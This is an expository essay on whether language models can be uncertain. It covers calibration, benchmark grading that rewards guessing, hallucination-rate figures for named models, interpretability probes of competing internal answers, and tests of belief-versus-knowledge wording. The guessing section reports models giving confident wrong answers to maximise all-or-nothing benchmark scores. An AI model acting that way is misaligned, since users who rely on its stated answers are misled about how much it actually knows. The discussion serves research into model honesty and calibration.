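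Kalai and colleagues explain why models tend to be well calibrated after the first phase of training. For each piece of text, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Suppose there are two possible continuations, and the model gives 0.9 to one that is right only 70% of the time. Its average penalty is −0.7 × ln 0.9 − 0.3 × ln 0.1, or about 0.76. With a probability of 0.7 the penalty would be about 0.61, so training pushes the probability down. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after the first phase, and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers.

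A calibrated 0.7 can therefore come from matching how often text continues in a certain way. It is also a probability of words, which vary for reasons that have nothing to do with doubt. Compare two models that answer Ruth's question:

| Probability | First model's reply | Second model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "1932" | "1932" |
| 0.3 | "It opened in 1932" | "1930" |
| 0.3 | "The bridge opened in 1932" | "1931" |

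Two models can spread their probabilities equally even if one always gives the same date in different words and the other gives different dates. A researcher therefore has to add up the replies that mean the same thing before she treats the spread as doubt. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each fact can be written in only one way, as when a prompt asks for a birthday as two numbers. Even a spread across different dates may come from an ambiguous question. If a bridge opened to trains in 1930 and to cars in 1932, a model asked when it opened could divide its answers between the two years without any doubt about either event.

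Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes between a thinker who is uncertain and one whose information leaves a question open. A person might be completely sure that intelligent aliens exist although her evidence doesn't settle it, or doubt that she can learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that she can. Similarly, a neural network's data can be ambiguous without the network being uncertain. People who label product reviews may disagree about whether "Thanks a lot" is sarcastic, and a network trained on their labels may still class every such review as sincere.

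Rosa then considers a network that gives a claim a probability of 0.85, inside a larger program that treats anything above 0.8 as true and reasons and acts accordingly. Rosa thinks it is simpler to say that the program has no uncertainty than that it has uncertainty and ignores it, because the 0.85 never makes the program hesitate over a decision that depends on the claim. Rosa acknowledges that this view prevents us from criticising the program for ignoring its own doubts, which we would like to do.

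Applying this standard to a single conversation seems too hasty. A chatbot that turns a probability of 0.7 into a flat "1932", and then treats the date as settled, would not count as uncertain about the bridge. Ruth prints 1932 on her quiz sheet without a question mark, and her doubt shows only when someone suggests a bronze plaque. A model's doubt might also show only when the stakes change. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the strongest models made different decisions about the same patient when the threshold for screening changed. Rosa's test is more convincing if it covers everything the model is disposed to do, including what it would do if a mistake had serious consequences.

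Rosa also argues that some uncertainty isn't divided confidence. Maria, a pupil, knows that there are eight planets and wonders which is the largest, but she hasn't learned their names, so she has no candidates to divide her confidence among. She also doesn't need to think about her own knowledge to wonder this. Rosa holds that young children and animals can have an open question without any opinion about what they know. If so, an animal that lacks Marcus's concept of knowledge can still be uncertain, though it can't recognise, as Ruth does, that it may not know.

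To leave a question open, a system needs some way to withhold judgment. Rosa points out that a network whose only possible outputs are "mammal" and "not a mammal" has to classify every animal as one or the other. A language model doesn't have to, because it can output "I don't know".

### Guessing and declining

Models often answer when they could decline. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, though his birthday is in the autumn. The different dates suggest that the model's confidence was widely divided, yet it never declined to answer.

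Some of these mistakes begin in the first phase of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after that phase.

This explains the wrong dates, but not why later training fails to replace them with "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a mistake or a blank, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it, as in Ruth's quiz when mistakes lost no points. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first declines to answer those 40 questions and scores 60. The second guesses and averages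 70, with 30 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each mistake, the second model would average only 40.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used all-or-nothing grading, and only the tenth could give any credit for "I don't know". They propose stating the grading rule in the question. For example, a tester might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points. A model could then do well at every threshold by changing when it declines. Such tests would also help with Rosa's question, because if a model declined more as the threshold rose, its confidence would be affecting what it did.

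The argument shows what would maximise a score, and so what developers have reason to build if they choose models by score. It doesn't establish how much of today's guessing comes from grading. But if guessing is largely a habit learned in training, developers should be able to reduce it without making their models less knowledgeable.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall and measures guessing separately from knowledge. It takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines, and reports the share that the model answered wrongly. The company published the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and the other figures in late October.

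| Model | Effort setting | Share of questions not answered correctly on which it gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so the Gemini models and the other two were not tested under quite the same conditions.

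These rates can mislead because they leave out the questions that a model gets right. Artificial Analysis also reports a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and *a* is the percentage that Opus got right, then

*a* − 0.5 × (100 − *a*) = 48,

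which makes *a* about 65. Opus therefore got about 17% of all the questions wrong, and declined or only partly answered another 17%. The same calculation for Carbon gives about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered. So Opus gave more right answers, but it also answered far more of the questions that it should have left alone.

A model can have a low rate of guessing without doubting particular answers. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. On an earlier version of the test, in September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But Carbon can't have been declining at random. Of its answers that were either right or wrong, about 93% were right. If the questions it skipped had been no harder for it than the ones it answered, it would have got about 93% of the whole test right by answering everything,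 and no model at the time had got more than 68%. Something in Carbon therefore separates questions it can answer from questions it can't.

Carbon may have learned just a crude rule, to decline questions about obscure people, much as critics thought Natua the dolphin might have learned to decline tones near a certain pitch. Carbon would show better evidence of doubt about its own memory if it answered one question about an obscure person and declined another that looked just as hard, depending on which fact it had retained.

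The rates have also changed quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, with no loss of accuracy. In November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% although it was the most accurate of the 40 models tested. Artificial Analysis has since removed some of the easier questions, so that 88% is only roughly comparable with Gemini 4's 11%, but the change in questions alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

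All this fits the view that guessing depends heavily on training. It also means that a model's rate of guessing is a poor measure of its doubt. Two models could have the same credence in every answer but guess at different rates, just as Ruth would leave more blanks if the quizmaster raised the penalty. GPT-6.2 Astra may have as many doubts as Gemini 4 Carbon and answer anyway. Ruth also answers despite her doubts, but she tells her friend that she isn't sure.

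### Two answers competing inside a network

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) followed two rival answers inside each of two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, as it reasoned. A typical prompt stated that, according to an encyclopedia, the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital of France. The model wrote out some reasoning, then gave a final answer.

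To find out which answer dominated at a given point in the reasoning, the researchers copied the list of numbers that one layer of the network held at that point and pasted it into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted the list as carrying Paris. They repeated this for many points and layers, then subtracted the share of lists carrying the wrong answer from the share carrying the right one. A result of 1 would mean that only the right answer was present, and −1 only the wrong one.

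| What the prompt added to a factual question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory for facts is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |

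These are median results. Both models gave more weight to the encyclopedia than to Reddit, as a sensible reader would. But a bare assertion moved them almost as far as the encyclopedia did.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these internal representations beliefs because they guide what the model does next. The word is generous, since a network might represent New York strongly while rejecting it. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by averaging over the whole reasoning process, and the balance between answers did correlate with the final answer. When they also repeatedly added the losing answer's representation during the reasoning, the final probabilities on factual questions shifted towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A shift counted even if the model's answer stayed the same.

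So a network can hold two competing answers, which is at least something like divided confidence. The warning about unreliable memory comes closer to challenging the model's grounds for its answer, but it had little effect. If Ruth learned that she often misremembers dates, she should become less sure of 1932. The models may also have become less sure without the measure showing it, because it measures how easily an answer can be read from the network, which isn't the same as the model's confidence in that answer.

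A further experiment tested whether the models could monitor this competition. Each model saw 30 questions, each with an unexplained label of 1, 2 or 3 for how strongly one answer had dominated when the model reasoned about it. The model then labeled new questions, where guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, and Llama hardly did better than chance.

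The models could have reached these scores by noticing patterns in the questions. To check, the researchers inserted the wrong answer's representation into Gemma's network without changing the text. On factual questions, Gemma then gave that answer the highest label in 47% of cases, up from 17%. Its reports therefore depended partly on its internal state, not only on patterns in the text.

Still, the labels recorded how prominent an answer was. Ruth can notice that 1932 keeps coming to mind without having a view about whether her memory is reliable, and she says "I believe" because of her view about its reliability. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and it is unknown how a model might use such monitoring to revise its answers.

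### Whether "wait" marks a change

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, that may be the other bridge" before they change direction. Such sentences look very much like second thoughts, but there is little direct evidence about what happens inside a network when a model writes them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave comparing internal changes with written text to later work. Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment gives some indirect evidence. Their model's preferred move had usually settled hundreds of tokens before the model stated a decision, so a written "wait" might also come well after the change it appears to mark.

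The word "wait" may still matter, because everything a model writes affects what it writes next. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which written steps clearly help. When asked to give only the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 said two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D. Writing "wait" could likewise cause hesitation by making a model look at an answer again, even if nothing had previously counted against that answer.

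A researcher could test this by measuring the balance between Paris and New York just before and just after each "wait", and at similar points where the model wrote something else. If the balance had usually begun to move before the word appeared, the word would reflect that change. If the balance never moved, she would have good reason to call the word a mannerism. She could also insert "wait" at random points. If that moved the balance just as much, the model's own use of the word would tell her little about whether it had been in doubt.

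Even if a model wrote "wait" after a real shift in its confidence, this would show that it had judged its grounds for the belief only if the word also appeared more often after the Reddit post than after the encyclopedia.

### Words for belief and evidence

A speaker who says "1932, I believe" needs to know how believing differs from knowing. *Belief in the Machine* introduces *KaBLE*, a set of 13,000 questions that tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

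The published version of *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* covers 24 models, and all of them had trouble when the user's belief was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, gave the same task to ten open models with 18 different expressions in place of "believe", using 500 true claims and 500 false ones. The gap between accuracy on true and false claims depended heavily on the expression, so wording is a better explanation for the gap than a failure to understand what a belief is.

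| What the user says | Accuracy on true claims minus accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that ..." | 50 points |
| "I am certain that ..." | 49 points |
| "I believe that ..." | 28 points |
| "I seriously doubt that ..." | −14 points |

Nguyen and Salim argue that the models were checking the claim instead of answering a question about the user. That would explain why the gap reverses for doubt. A model that checks the facts will tend to tell a user that she doesn't doubt a true claim, even though she has just said she does. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses were mainly fact-checking. On false claims, these responses were correct only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

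When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check facts, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". When they told the models to check, it fell to 37%. So the models could usually report what the user believed when the instructions made clear that this was the question. Forbidding fact-checking helped less with "vaguely remember", where accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, and leading ones may behave differently.

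These tests concern the user's beliefs, so the results don't show whether a model recognises its own doubts. A model could misreport what the user believes and still answer "I'm not sure" in the right places. It could also answer every question about the user correctly but guess at every date.

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) studies a skill closer to Ruth's, fitting words to the strength of evidence. It follows a scheme from linguistics that divides the meaning of words like "may" and "must" into evidence and commitment. "Commitment" here means a speaker's degree of confidence, from neutral to full support, and doesn't imply that she is answerable for anything.

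In the first experiment, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two of the boxes, the toy must be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy may be in either of the others. Eight open models had to choose between "must" and "may". The best, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 95.3% of the time. A much smaller model, Qwen2-7B, was right 51.2% of the time, but it got both versions of a story right in only 2.4% of cases. It must have chosen the same word for both versions nearly every time, so its "may" carried hardly any information about the evidence.

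All the models did better when the evidence left one possibility and the answer was "must" than when it left several and called for a hedge, "may".

A second experiment asked the models to choose between "know", "believe" and "doubt" in stories where one character moves an object without another knowing. The best model was right 72.8% of the time, and no model got all eight statements about a story right in more than 5.6% of stories. The models did much better on statements of fact than on statements about what a character believed. These models are now old, and the large ones did much better than the small ones, so current models may well have no trouble with either task.

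A model that can choose the word that fits the evidence might not use that word for its own answers. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models tended not to express uncertainty when their answers were wrong. The stories about boxes state all the evidence in the prompt, whereas a model asked about a bridge has to judge evidence contained only in its own network. It might choose "may" for every toy and still say "It opened in 1932" when it is guessing about the bridge.
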